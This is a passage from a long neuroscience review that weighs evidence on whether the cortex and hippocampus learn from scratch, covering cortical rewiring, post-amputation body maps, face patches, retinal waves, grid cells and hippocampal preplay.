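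In people, *Nonverbal Communication Processing in Deaf Adults* reports that auditory areas respond to sights in adults who lost their hearing before or after they learned to speak, and even in adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. This finding is hard to explain by a slow rebuilding of the cortex in childhood, and it suggests that some visual signals reach these areas in everyone.

### The case against takeover

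The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer make the most thorough case against these interpretations in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They argue that an area has changed its function only if it responds to a new input, it performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and the rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour. They review the famous cases and conclude that none convincingly meets all three conditions.

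Makin and Krakauer treat the ferrets as the hardest case. The input and the map of angles were both new, and the animals used the pathway. But in testing they mainly had to report a light, which doesn't require cells that prefer particular angles, so nobody showed that the new map did anything. The test with stripes of different widths required more than detection, but it didn't depend on angle either. Makin and Krakauer add that the visual and auditory areas already share a basic design. Both receive strong input from the thalamus in a middle layer, amplify it through local loops and sharpen it by inhibition. They doubt that a region without this design, such as the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, would have done as well.

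Sur's group had similarly suggested in 2000 that the primary sensory areas perform much the same operations on whatever input they receive. This is close to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, restricted to the sensory areas. The sceptics deny that auditory cortex learned a new operation, because they think its usual one works for vision too. An advocate of one general cortical algorithm could accept most of that argument.

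Makin and Krakauer's argument about blindness relies on evidence from sighted people. When sighted people trained in Braille read it, they too activate a visual area that responds to written words. Activity patterns in sighted people's visual cortex also carry some information about what kind of object made a sound, and in blind people these patterns resemble the ones that pictures evoke in the sighted. They infer that the non-visual input was there all along and that blindness amplified it. They also find it suspicious that magnetic pulses disrupted Braille reading more when applied over the visual cortex than over the hand area of the touch cortex. Later work found that pulses over the visual cortex impair blind people's processing of word meanings, so the pulses may have disrupted the Braille readers' understanding of words rather than their sense of touch. If so, the visual cortex was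 doing something even further from vision than touch is, unless the pulses had spread to language areas elsewhere, which Makin and Krakauer think possible.

Xiao and colleagues accept that the three conditions are a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. They reply that strengthening an existing input does not seem enough to explain why activity in the visual cortex of blind people varies with the difficulty of a sum or a sentence. But they don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation there.

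### Body maps before and after amputation

The touch cortex contains a map of the body in which the hand lies next to the face. In monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm, the hand's part of the map responded to touch on the face. Scans of human amputees seemed to show the same thing. According to *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses*, Flor and colleagues linked this change to pain in the missing limb, though a later review found the evidence limited.

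Comparing amputees with other people cannot show whether an individual's map has changed, so Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults twice before they lost an arm and again three and six months afterwards. They scanned one again after 18 months and another after five years. During the scans, the participants moved their fingers, lips and toes. After surgery, they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which they could still feel.

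The maps of the hand and lips stayed where they were, and the lips did not spread into the hand's territory. A program trained on the scans from before surgery to tell which finger a person was moving still worked on the missing fingers. Its accuracy was about 90% after 18 months in one participant and 67% after five years in another, both better than chance. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) had already reported finger maps decades after amputation, but it had no scans from before the amputation for comparison.

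Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University, raised two objections in Askham (2025), *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*. The first was that the participants' injuries may have changed their maps before the first scan. The second was that the monkey experiments used touch, whereas the participants moved or tried to move, so the signals may have come from the brain's own movement commands. Makin, who led the study, answered that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, and that the lip map did not shift. That is a good answer for the lips, but it does not apply to the missing hand, which cannot be touched.

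The three participants were adults, so their scans show that a mature map can outlast the loss of its input, but not how the map formed. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have seen remapping in children. A map learned in infancy could be as stable as an inborn one.

### The limits of age and existing connections

Age matters in many of these cases. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect. Makin and Krakauer point out that many of these cells respond to both eyes from the start, so the kittens' brains may only have strengthened connections they already had.

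*Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports that each week surgery is delayed for babies born with dense cataracts reduces the sharpness of vision they eventually reach. Yet some children who gained sight as late as age twelve could see something immediately and were fooled by a standard visual illusion, so their visual cortex could still support vision. The age at which people become blind also affects how they use the visual cortex. Xiao and colleagues report stronger or more specialised responses there to speech and mathematics in people blind from birth than in those who lost their sight as adults, though some other responses differ little between the two groups.

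Existing connections set a second limit. Even in people born without eyes, activity in neighbouring visual areas is correlated in the pattern expected from a map of visual space. Most children who have a stroke around the time of birth have lasting disabilities, although a young brain should be able to reassign the lost work if any patch can learn any job. Some of these children develop normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, but they rely on the matching areas on the right, which already help with language in healthy people.

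The evidence therefore indicates that, early in life, some areas of cortex can take on work normally done elsewhere if they receive suitable signals and their existing connections let the rest of the brain use the results. Nobody has shown that every area can learn every job.

Even complete flexibility would not show that the cortex learns from scratch. An engineer can retrain a network that already recognises animals to recognise tumours, so a network's ability to change doesn't mean that it began with random connections. The auditory cortex might likewise start with innate circuits that work equally well on sound and light, such as circuits for detecting sudden changes. Researchers tested the rewired ferrets as adults, after months of seeing, so the results don't rule this out. Rigidity would not refute the model either, since a circuit can do all its learning in infancy and then stop changing.

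## What is already organised in the cortex at birth?

Researchers have recorded from the cortex of animals around the time their eyes opened, or scanned animals within days of birth, and found a good deal of order. Cells already prefer edges at particular angles, and whole areas already form maps of the visual scene. Byrnes can accept these findings because the nervous system fires in patterns before the animal can see, and his definition of learning from scratch allows a circuit to learn from those patterns. It is less clear what finding would contradict his view.

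### Tuned cells in animals that have never seen

Cats and ferrets are born with their eyes closed, which makes them useful for studying when cells in the visual cortex become tuned to particular angles. Kittens open their eyes after about a week and ferrets after about a month. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* reports that cells in both species are already substantially tuned to angle when the eyes open. Some blurred light passes through closed eyelids and might have trained the cells, but researchers also found tuned cells in ferrets that had lived in the dark since before their cortex could respond to that light.

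The orderly arrangement of these cells also appears early. *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* describes maps of preferred angle in ferrets whose eyes had not yet opened, and normal maps in kittens deprived of sight for their first three weeks. Longer deprivation degraded the maps, so kittens can form them without sight but need it to maintain them. In monkeys and ferrets, more of the cortex is devoted to horizontal and vertical edges than to slanted ones, even in animals that did not grow up among mostly horizontal and vertical edges.

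The early tuning is incomplete. According to *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset*, it is fairly weak in ferrets with no visual experience and grows substantially over the first week or two of sight. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* found that inhibitory neurons in the upper layers of ferret cortex become tuned to angle only after the eyes open, and that four to seven days of sight are enough. Many cells in the adult ferret's cortex also prefer edges moving in one direction. *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity* reports that this preference is very weak at eye opening and needs sight to develop. Mice develop it without sight, according to *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain*.

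The need for visual experience also differs between layers of the cortex. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* reports that ferrets need vision for normal responses in the layers above layer 4, but not in layer 4, where signals from the thalamus arrive. This fits the idea that the upper layers must learn to interpret signals from layer 4. In mice, however, tuning in the upper layers keeps maturing even when the animals live in the dark, so those layers either need no training or get it from something other than light.

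### Maps in newborn monkeys

Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two macaques aged 10 and 18 days. Only the visual part of the thalamus and the outer part of the primary visual cortex responded to films, so the researchers instead recorded for about 50 minutes in the dark while each monkey slept or sat quietly. They looked for places whose activity rose and fell together, as strongly connected places tend to do. When the same monkeys were more than 18 months old and could hold their gaze still, the researchers mapped their visual areas directly and laid the borders over the newborn scans.

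Across 16 visual areas, each area's activity matched that of the same area in the opposite hemisphere most closely, then its neighbours, then more distant areas. The areas also fell into the two pathways known from adults, one running towards the temporal lobe and the other towards the parietal lobe. Scans of the newborn monkeys could also be used to predict which distance from the centre of gaze each patch of cortex would later serve. These predictions differed from the later maps by 2.2 degrees on average, over a range of 10 degrees. Predictions from resting scans of the same monkeys at about three years old differed by 1.4 degrees on average. Simulated noise put through the same analysis produced no matches between the hemispheres.

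Two monkeys are a small sample, and even the younger had been seeing for ten days. Arcaro and Livingstone answer that nerve fibres grow by only 0.4 to 1.4 millimetres a day, so the wiring must have begun before birth. This argument is convincing for the long connections, though ten days of sight might have sharpened the details. The scans show only which places connect to which, and in Byrnes's model the genome can supply those connections.

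The genome may not need to specify each visual map. *Topographic organization across foveal visual areas in macaques* describes a theory in which chemical signals or incoming fibres first mark out just two areas, the primary visual cortex and the motion area MT. Neighbouring maps then form around them, under the constraint that adjacent columns of cells must respond to overlapping parts of the scene.

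### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Adult macaques have several patches of cortex in the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to objects. Newborns don't have these patches, although many researchers have been persuaded that they are innate because they sit in nearly the same places in every animal. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes scans of four normally reared infants as their patches emerged. In the two monkeys scanned at 10 and 18 days, the patches appeared only at about 200 days. At birth, the area where the middle patch would form already responded more strongly to the centre of gaze.

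In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017), staff wearing welders' masks raised three macaques by hand. The macaques had toys, moving furry surrogates and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They saw no faces except in tests, which started after 90 days and took at most two hours a week.

Four normally reared monkeys had strong face patches by 200 days. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face responses or none, but they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand patches were, if anything, larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres in the region measured, against 202 in the other monkeys. The map of distance from the centre of gaze was also normal in the two deprived monkeys tested. So the deprivation had not simply made that part of the brain less responsive overall.

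The researchers also tracked the monkeys' eyes as they looked at 19 pictures with prominent faces and hands. The normally reared monkeys looked more at faces, long before their face patches appeared. The deprived monkeys looked more at hands, which were probably the most interesting moving things in their lives. Arcaro and colleagues propose that an infant learns what is worth looking at and looks straight at it, so its image repeatedly activates the part of the map that serves the centre of gaze, and this activity builds a patch there. Faces also have many curves, and in one infant monkey tested at 186 days, this central part of the map already responded more strongly to curved shapes.

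This explanation accounts for both the missing patches and the fixed locations. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* argues that experience alone cannot explain why patches form in the same place in every member of a species, so some map must already be there. *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone, 2019) concludes that face processing develops by the same rules as the rest of the cortex and needs no programme of its own.

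The deprived monkeys could have been born with a face area that later deteriorated, as the kittens' orientation maps did after long deprivation. Researchers saw the kittens' maps before they deteriorated, but nobody has found face patches in a newborn monkey. Scans could miss scattered face cells that do not yet form a patch, so the monkeys could still have been born with such cells and lost them.

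*Face processing in animal models* draws the opposite conclusion from other experiments, in which Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing faces still preferred faces to objects. Arcaro and colleagues point out that in one of those experiments the deprived animals' preference was not statistically significant. Even a real preference might come from a mechanism below the cortex, as Morton and Johnson proposed for human newborns.

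A computer experiment suggests that learning from images without faces may be enough to produce some response to faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training set of a network that recognises objects. The trained network could still categorise faces and tell them apart without significant deficits, and it developed units that preferred faces, though less specifically than usual. The deprived monkeys' temporal cortex also responded to faces to some extent, though less than to hands or objects. A response to faces in an animal that has never seen one therefore does not prove that it inherited a face template.

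### What two-month-old babies' brains distinguish

Researchers lose much of the data when they scan babies, who have to lie still and awake. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports usable scans from 9 of 17 babies, aged three to eight months. Eight of the nine had regions that responded more strongly to faces or scenes, arranged much as in adults.

Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, pooled two sets of scans from 65 babies aged 2.6 to 9.6 months who watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. Only 33 babies provided enough data for the main measurements. Even at two to five months, babies responded more to faces than to the other films in three regions, including the fusiform face area, which adults use to recognise people. A fourth region did not show this difference at that age.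 In 2022 the same group had reported areas in babies that responded preferentially to bodies and scenes. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* finds scene-selective regions at two to nine months, before babies can move around by themselves.

*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest group of very young babies. The researchers scanned 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds while the babies looked at pictures from twelve categories. They left out faces because humans probably have special mechanisms for them. At two months, activity in high-level visual cortex already differed between categories, and between living and non-living things. The match between this activity and a simple living/non-living division, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine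 months and 0.66 in adults. The activity also resembled that of an artificial network, which suggests that a brain could learn these categories from what it sees.

Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp give a later date. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports no clear response to faces in 17 babies of three to four months, and finds that such responses emerge only after four months. Differences in method might explain the later date, since the babies with electrodes watched a rapid stream of pictures, and scalp electrodes can miss weak activity that a scanner picks up.

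Even the youngest of these babies was about two months old and had spent much of that time near faces, so the human results don't contradict learning from scratch. But they don't fit easily with the monkey results. Monkeys mature several times faster than humans, yet their face patches appeared after six months of age, later than the first face responses in human babies. Humans may learn faces faster, or the tests on the two species may have measured different things. Only scans of babies who had seen almost no faces could show whether humans start with something that monkeys lack.

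### How the retina trains the brain in the dark

Before the eye can respond properly to light, cells in the inner retina fire spontaneously and excite their neighbours, so activity sweeps across the retina in waves. In mice, the waves spread through direct electrical contact between cells before birth, through the release of acetylcholine for roughly the first ten days of life, and then through the release of glutamate until the eyes open at about two weeks. Cells that have just fired stay inactive for a while, so the next wave starts somewhere else. The waves travel along the optic nerve and reach the thalamus, the superior colliculus and the visual cortex.

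A wave of activity crossing the retina carries information that random firing would not. Suppose a cortical cell receives weak signals from scattered places on the retina, and its connections strengthen when their signals arrive together and weaken when they arrive alone. Neighbouring places fire together whenever a wave passes, so the cell comes to depend on one small neighbourhood. Because the front of a wave is roughly a line, the cell can also come to respond most strongly to lines at one angle. Before the animal has seen anything, its connections then reflect two facts about the visible world, that nearby points tend to look alike and that it contains edges.

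To test whether the waves matter, Jianhua Cang, Michael Stryker and colleagues studied mice that lack an acetylcholine receptor, which disrupts the waves of the first week. In their 2005 study, the fibres from the thalamus formed a blurred map in the visual cortex. Blocking the waves with a drug during that week had the same effect, which shows that the blurring came from the loss of normal waves and not from some other effect of the mutation. In 2008 Cang and colleagues studied mice that lacked both the receptor and ephrin-As, molecules that guide growing fibres. The map nearly vanished along the horizontal axis of the visual scene but stayed fairly normal along the vertical one. Genes can therefore lay out a rough map without orderly waves, and the waves sharpen it.

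Ferrets respond somewhat differently from mice to changes in retinal waves. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* describes an experiment in which a drug made the waves more frequent in ferrets aged 15 to 25 days. Cells in their visual thalamus came to respond to smaller parts of the scene, as they normally do later in development. In another experiment, destroying certain retinal cells made the waves smaller, but the fibres from the two eyes still separated normally. In mice, smaller waves disrupt this separation.

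Cells also depend on activity to develop their tuning to particular angles. In 1993 Barbara Chapman and Stryker blocked all firing in the visual cortex of young ferrets, and the cells' tuning stayed at its immature level. This experiment comes closest to showing that the cortex needs activity, and not just time, to become properly tuned. But some cells were already tuned when it began, so the origin of that early tuning is still unknown.

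In 2021 Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported that retinal waves can resemble the visual experience of moving forward. When an animal moves forward, the image of its surroundings sweeps across the retina in a predictable direction. For a short period before mice open their eyes, their retinal waves tend to travel in that direction. This bias depends on the same retinal circuit that detects the direction of motion in adult mice. When the researchers disrupted the bias over a long period, neurons in the superior colliculus developed abnormal responses to the direction of motion.

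This finding is awkward for a strict division between the subsystems, because the colliculus belongs to Byrnes's steering subsystem. If retinal waves train the cortex, they seem to train the colliculus in a similar way. Byrnes could say that the colliculus already works without the waves, which only adjust it, while the cortex has to learn everything useful it does. That may be right, but Ge and colleagues did not test it.

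Natural vision may not be able to replace the waves. Griswold and Van Hooser (2025), in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, opened one or both eyes of ferrets at 25 days, about a week early, while the waves were still running. The animals then had two hours of visual experience a day for four days. This brief exposure made cells in the visual cortex develop abnormally. Light can also trigger waves at that age, so the experiment doesn't show whether the early images or the disturbed waves caused the abnormalities.

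### Genes, self-made activity or a rough plan

Each kind of early organisation could have one of three origins. Genes might specify the connections directly, the young nervous system might learn from its own firing, or genes might specify only a rough architecture that shapes what the animal learns later.

| Origin of the order | What should happen if researchers silence all firing during growth | Best example so far | Does Byrnes's definition allow it? |
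|---|---|---|---|
| Genes specify the useful connections | The circuit works as soon as firing resumes | None established in the cortex | No |
| Learning from self-generated activity | The order is missing or much cruder | Sharpening of the visual map by retinal waves | Yes |
| Rough architecture that biases later learning | The rough plan appears, but specific abilities need experience | Face patches in macaques | Yes |

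The definition of learning from scratch excludes only fine connections that are useful before any learning. It therefore allows most of the early order that researchers have found, which is coarse, depends at least partly on activity, or both. Direct genetic wiring remains most plausible for the tuning of single cells to angle, because some of that tuning appears at an earlier stage of development than any at which researchers have silenced the tissue.

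Brain organoids, small balls of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, might offer a cleaner test because they have no eyes or body and so no sensory experience. In 2025 Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues recorded from human and mouse organoids and found that some neurons fired in a consistent order during bursts of activity, while others fired more flexibly. Slices of newborn mouse cortex showed similar patterns. Neurons that the researchers had separated and regrown in a flat dish did not, so the way the tissue assembles itself seems to matter. The team argued that the sequences come from an innate architecture and not from experience. Whether firing sequences are innate or learned is also a question for the hippocampus.

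Sensory experience can't explain the regular firing order in the organoids, but learning might, because their neurons fire constantly and the connections between them may change as a result. Testing Byrnes's hypothesis would also require knowing whether the order helps an animal before it has learned to use it. Organoids can't be used to find this out, because an organoid has no tasks to perform.

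### Could any finding count against the hypothesis?

The commenter who had asked Byrnes when a brain counts as "initialised" also gave him reasons to doubt that cortical wiring starts out random. Neighbouring cells in layer 4 have similar properties, so even if they connected at random to the layer above, evolution could use their arrangement to prepare that layer. The connections also don't look random, since they reach particular parts of the receiving cells. And in animals that have never seen, cells are already tuned to angle.

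Byrnes asked whether the last point would still hold without retinal waves. The commenter answered that blocking the waves damages the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes, and that mice with less orderly waves cannot follow moving stripes. This answer supports Byrnes's position more than the commenter's, because if the order depends on the waves, Byrnes's definition counts it as learned.

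The commenter argued more convincingly that information from the genome can enter through learning itself. In an extreme case, a learning rule could begin by setting every connection to its adult value. Such a brain would start out useless and become useful by following a learning rule, so it would satisfy Byrnes's definition, though nobody would want to say that it learned from scratch. Something similar happens on a smaller scale in mice. The mouse's genes build a circuit in the retina that produces waves resembling forward motion, and the brain learns from these waves about motion it has not yet encountered.

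In a separate exchange, Byrnes and a commenter disagreed about how much the brain could learn from the waves. The commenter, who researched spontaneous activity and admitted to a bias, argued that the waves evolved to train the brain in advance. They might even train it better than real scenes, the commenter thought, because evolution had shaped them to progress from coarse patterns to detailed ones. Byrnes answered that the waves must carry a tiny fraction of a percent of the information in an adult brain, and suggested that they might shorten development by only a few days, since the brain would soon learn the same things from real scenes. Neither had direct evidence. The commenter proposed training one artificial network on waves presented in stages and another on the same number of natural images, but did not report a result.

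Byrnes also pointed out that he had been learning for about 1.2 billion seconds since birth, compared with about 21 million in the womb. The commenter objected that early seconds count for more because the developing brain changes more easily. Results from ferrets support this objection. In *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset*, researchers opened four animals' eyes early, and all four became more selective for the artificial pattern they were shown. After natural eye opening, seeing a pattern no longer shaped the cells in this way, though activity still helped them mature. So activity before eye opening may have more influence than its short duration suggests, although this doesn't show that it carries much information.

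The hypothesis is therefore compatible with almost any order found in a newborn's cortex, provided that some neural firing came first. This makes it hard to refute by observation alone, but an experiment could refute it. Researchers would have to silence the cortex and its inputs from the time the first connections form, let firing resume, and test the animal at once. If the animal immediately did something useful, and stopped when they silenced the cortex again, the cortex would contain useful connections that it had not learned. A single small reflex might count as one of Byrnes's minor exceptions, but a general ability to recognise objects or guide movement would refute his claim about the cortex.

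In 2024 Dániel Barabási, Gregor Schuhknecht and Florian Engert did a similar experiment in fish, raising zebrafish larvae in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses. Once they had washed it out, the fish swam in the direction of moving stripes with 75% to 90% accuracy, and their neurons were tuned without any activity to train them. This shows that genes can wire a working visual circuit without practice. It also fits Byrnes's model, because the behaviour relies mainly on circuits in the midbrain and hindbrain, where he expects hardwired abilities. Nobody has done the equivalent in a mammal's cortex, and it would be difficult, because a mammal needs its brainstem active to breathe and long silence may injure the cortex. The closest experiment is Chapman and Stryker's in ferrets, whose cells did not mature when silenced.

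## Does the hippocampus start out empty?

The hippocampus looks like the easiest case for learning from scratch, because a memory store is useless until it holds memories. The hippocampus and the cortex next to it also track an animal's location. In 1978 John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the brain's map of space is innate, and compared their proposal to Immanuel Kant's idea that the mind supplies space as a framework for perception. If they were right, the map should develop even in an animal that has never explored anything.

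Neuroscientists study the map mainly through three kinds of neuron. A place cell fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. A grid cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. A head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points in one direction, wherever the animal is. Place cells are in the hippocampus, and researchers often record the other two in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Byrnes counts both areas as cortex, so in his model both should learn from scratch.

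### Rat pups on their first outings

Newborn rats cannot see or hear. Their eyes open at 13 to 15 days, and they begin to leave the nest at about 16 days. In 2010 two teams recorded from pups at that age. Rosamund Langston and colleagues worked at the Kavli Institute in Trondheim. The other team, in London, published its results as Wills, Cacucci and colleagues (2010), in *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*. Wills, Muessig and Cacucci (2014), in *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, later reviewed both studies:

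| Cell type | At about 16 days | Development afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Head-direction cells | as stable and as sharply tuned as in adults | little change |
| Place cells | mostly less stable than in adults, though some are just as good | gradual improvement, perhaps until 45 days |
| Grid cells | no stable grids | stable grids from about 20 days, then rapid improvement |

The two teams differed over grid cells. According to Scientific American's *Lost?*, Langston's team recorded early grid cells at 16 days. In the review, no grid counts as stable and adult-like before 20 days, so the disagreement seems to be about how rough a pattern can be and still count as a grid.

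O'Keefe and Nadel's prediction holds best for head-direction cells, which work before the pups have explored much. The London team also found that pups with more experience of the recording box did not have more mature cells of any type. But a pup moves around for two weeks before it leaves the nest, pushing into the heap of littermates and crawling around its mother. Its sense of balance works weakly from the first days of life, so it could have learned about turning before it could walk.

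On a platform 1.5 metres across, pups from 16 days of age could also find their way back to their littermates by a shorter route than they had taken on the way out, even in the dark and without smells or sounds. A critic of Byrnes could call this a useful spatial skill that appears on the first outing. Byrnes could answer that the pups had practised in the nest, or that the head-direction signal comes from below the cortex, since the head-direction circuit is closely connected to the balance system. In the second case, the head-direction cells in the cortex may just be passing on a signal computed by the steering subsystem.

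The hippocampus seems ready to learn by this age. Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, found that from 16 days, place cells form a new map in a new setting and recall the old map in a familiar one, even if some of the cues are missing. Byrnes's definition allows the genome to supply these abilities because they are not themselves memories. Rats begin to pass maze tests that depend on the hippocampus at about three weeks of age and reach adult performance at six to eight weeks. We would expect this delay if the circuit becomes useful by learning, but slow maturation would produce it too.

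### Rats raised without walls or corners

Even a pup in a laboratory cage has lived with straight walls, flat floors and right-angled corners. Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, removed these by raising rats for two to three months inside opaque spheres. Other rats grew up in opaque cubes or in large cages full of objects. Staff handled the animals in complete darkness, wearing night-vision goggles. The researchers then let the rats explore a square box, either 1 metre or 1.5 metres wide, and counted how many entorhinal cells passed a strict test for a grid pattern. About 1% of cells would pass by luck. These are the counts from the larger box:

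| Where the rats grew up | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 of 31 | 0 of 21 | 1 of 32 | 6 of 28 |
| Cube | 4 of 27 | 12 of 54 | 4 of 32 | not tested |
| Cage full of objects | 8 of 53 | 11 of 37 | 9 of 33 | not tested |

The rats raised in spheres had almost no grid cells at first but caught up within a week. Their head-direction cells were normal from the first day. Adult rats that grew up in cages full of objects and then spent more than ten weeks in a sphere kept their grid cells, so early experience of ordinary surroundings had a lasting effect.

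The grids may have been missing because the rats had to learn the grid pattern itself, or because they had the pattern all along and needed a few days to attach it to a room with corners. Ulsaker-Janke and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because many cells already fired in particular places inside the home sphere. But the sphere was too small to show whether those places formed a grid, and the cell counts are small.

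A newer preprint supports the idea that the pattern comes first. Grid cells work in groups whose members share the same spacing and orientation. When a rat has walked one grid spacing, the group returns to the same pattern of activity. The possible patterns therefore form a closed loop in each of two directions across the floor, and the two loops make the surface of a doughnut, or torus. The patterns of head-direction cells form a single ring, because a full turn brings back the original pattern. Researchers can detect these shapes from the joint firing of many cells, without knowing where the animal is.

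Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, found the ring in rat pups by the time they were nine days old and the torus by ten days. At that age a pup's eyes and ears are still closed, and it cannot walk on all fours. The patterns began to line up with landmarks at 15 to 16 days, and by three weeks the cells had stable grids. The researchers call the ring and the torus "instinctive computational motifs" and conclude that experience attaches a ready-made map to the outside world.

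This is the hardest finding in the hippocampal system for Byrnes's model to explain, because a torus depends on which cells connect to which, at a finer scale than the wiring between regions. Byrnes could argue that the pups' brains may have learned the pattern from spontaneous activity or from movements in the nest, since neurons fire long before the tenth day. The pattern might also count as architecture. Theorists can produce a torus with a simple rule, in which each cell on a sheet inhibits the cells at a certain distance from it, and the genome could plausibly specify a rule like that. Either way, a ten-day-old pup can't use the torus to work out where it is, because nothing yet connects the pattern to any place.

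### Sequences that come before the journey

Place cells fire in a fixed order as an animal runs along a track. In sleep or rest afterwards, bursts of activity lasting less than a second often repeat that order much faster. Neuroscientists call this replay, and many think it helps to store memories. In 2011 George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported that some bursts also matched the order in which cells would later fire on a stretch of track the animals had not yet visited. They called this preplay.

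Any set of cells will sometimes fire in the right order by luck, so the claim depends on the statistics. Dragoi and Tonegawa explain their test in *Development of schemas revealed by prior experience and NMDA receptor knock-out* (2013). They judged each burst separately, comparing the order of firing in the burst with the order along the track by a rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of cells, and d is the difference between a cell's positions in the two orders. They then shuffled the cells' order along the track 100 times. A burst counted as preplay if its correlation was higher than 97.5% of those from the shuffled orders.

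Suppose five cells, the smallest number allowed, fire in the order ABCDE along the track and ABCED in a burst. Two cells are each one position out of place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Although ρ is high, the burst fails the test because 5 of the 120 possible orders, or 4.2%, score at least 0.9. Only a perfect match passes, which happens by chance one time in 120. Since the animals ran the track in both directions, each burst had two chances to pass, so about 5% of bursts could pass by chance. By this test, preplay is real if clearly more than 5% of bursts pass.

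Silva, Feng and Foster reported in 2015 that they could not find preplay, in which place cells fire before a rat's first run on a track in the order they will fire during the run. They recorded hundreds of place cells while rats explored several new tracks. For all the bursts of firing in the sleep before the first run, they measured how well the order of firing correlated with the order of the cells' places on the track, then compared the results with those for thousands of shuffled orders. When they limited the analysis to 15 cells, the median strength of the correlation was 0.35 for the real order and 0.36 for the shuffled ones. They also estimated which positions on the track each burst represented, and found that bursts after the run traced a path but bursts before it did not. The path-like bursts did not form when rats received a drug during the run that blocks NMDA receptors, which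 many synapses need in order to change. Silva and colleagues concluded that the brain stores the sequences during experience.

Defenders of preplay answered that they could find it in two independent sets of recordings, and that statistical oversights could hide it. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* compared four ways of shuffling and found that the detection of replay depended on which one was used. Place cells often fire several spikes in quick succession, so a burst can seem to represent neighbouring positions at neighbouring moments for that reason alone. If a shuffle breaks up those runs of spikes, the real data will look more orderly than chance even when they are not. This could create false preplay and also exaggerate replay.

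Preplay might also be real without being innate. An adult animal has been learning all its life, and *Ripples Make Waves* raises the possibility that preplay merely results from earlier changes in its synapses. Some preplay may be planning. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats showed preplay of a path to food that they could see but had never entered. Their place cells might have been putting together a route from what the rats could see.

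Recent work from both sides suggests that experience and earlier patterns each contribute. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, rats took a new detour, and the fast sequences that accompanied their running matched short sequences from the sleep before. The match appeared several laps before any replay of the detour. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, researchers moved rats passively through space. The rats' place cells fired one after another, but the fast sequences that go with active running broke down, and there was no replay in the sleep that followed. This result is hard to explain if replay consists mainly of sequences that existed beforehand.

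### Sequences in young pups

Pups have had less time to learn, so preplay in pups would be better evidence that it is innate. Dragoi's laboratory reported in 2019 that activity during sleep matched single future locations in pups as young as 15 days, and whole future runs along a track from 17 days. But Muessig, Lasek and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Emergence of Hippocampal Replay and Theta Sequences during Post-natal Development*, found that before 21 days, the bursts of activity after a run mostly represented a single location. Longer paths appeared gradually up to 32 days. Their pups already knew the track, so the study did not test preplay. Still, it would be odd if 17-day-old pups could produce the sequence for a track they had never seen but rarely produced one for a track they had just left.

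In *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal sequential cell assemblies*, Farooq and Dragoi (2024) tested whether preplay depends on growing up with straight lines. They raised five rats in translucent spheres until 24 days of age and compared them with five raised in ordinary cages. On their first run along a straight track, the sphere-raised rats had working place cells, from which the researchers could estimate a rat's position to within about 5 centimetres, as accurately as in the other group. The sphere-raised rats also showed preplay of the track, but less often. Their place cells responded in similar ways to the two ends of the track, as if it curved round on itself like the walls of their home. Four days on straight tracks largely removed these differences.

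Farooq and Dragoi regard the brain's model of straight-line space as largely innate. Their results support the more limited claim that preplay doesn't require growing up with straight lines, though doing so adds to the patterns available.

### Ready-made patterns or random ones?

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues in *The Brain from Inside Out* that genetically programmed wiring can produce rich patterns of activity without any experience. He compares these patterns to a "preexisting dictionary of nonsense words". In his view, a pattern acquires meaning when the brain matches it with an important event.

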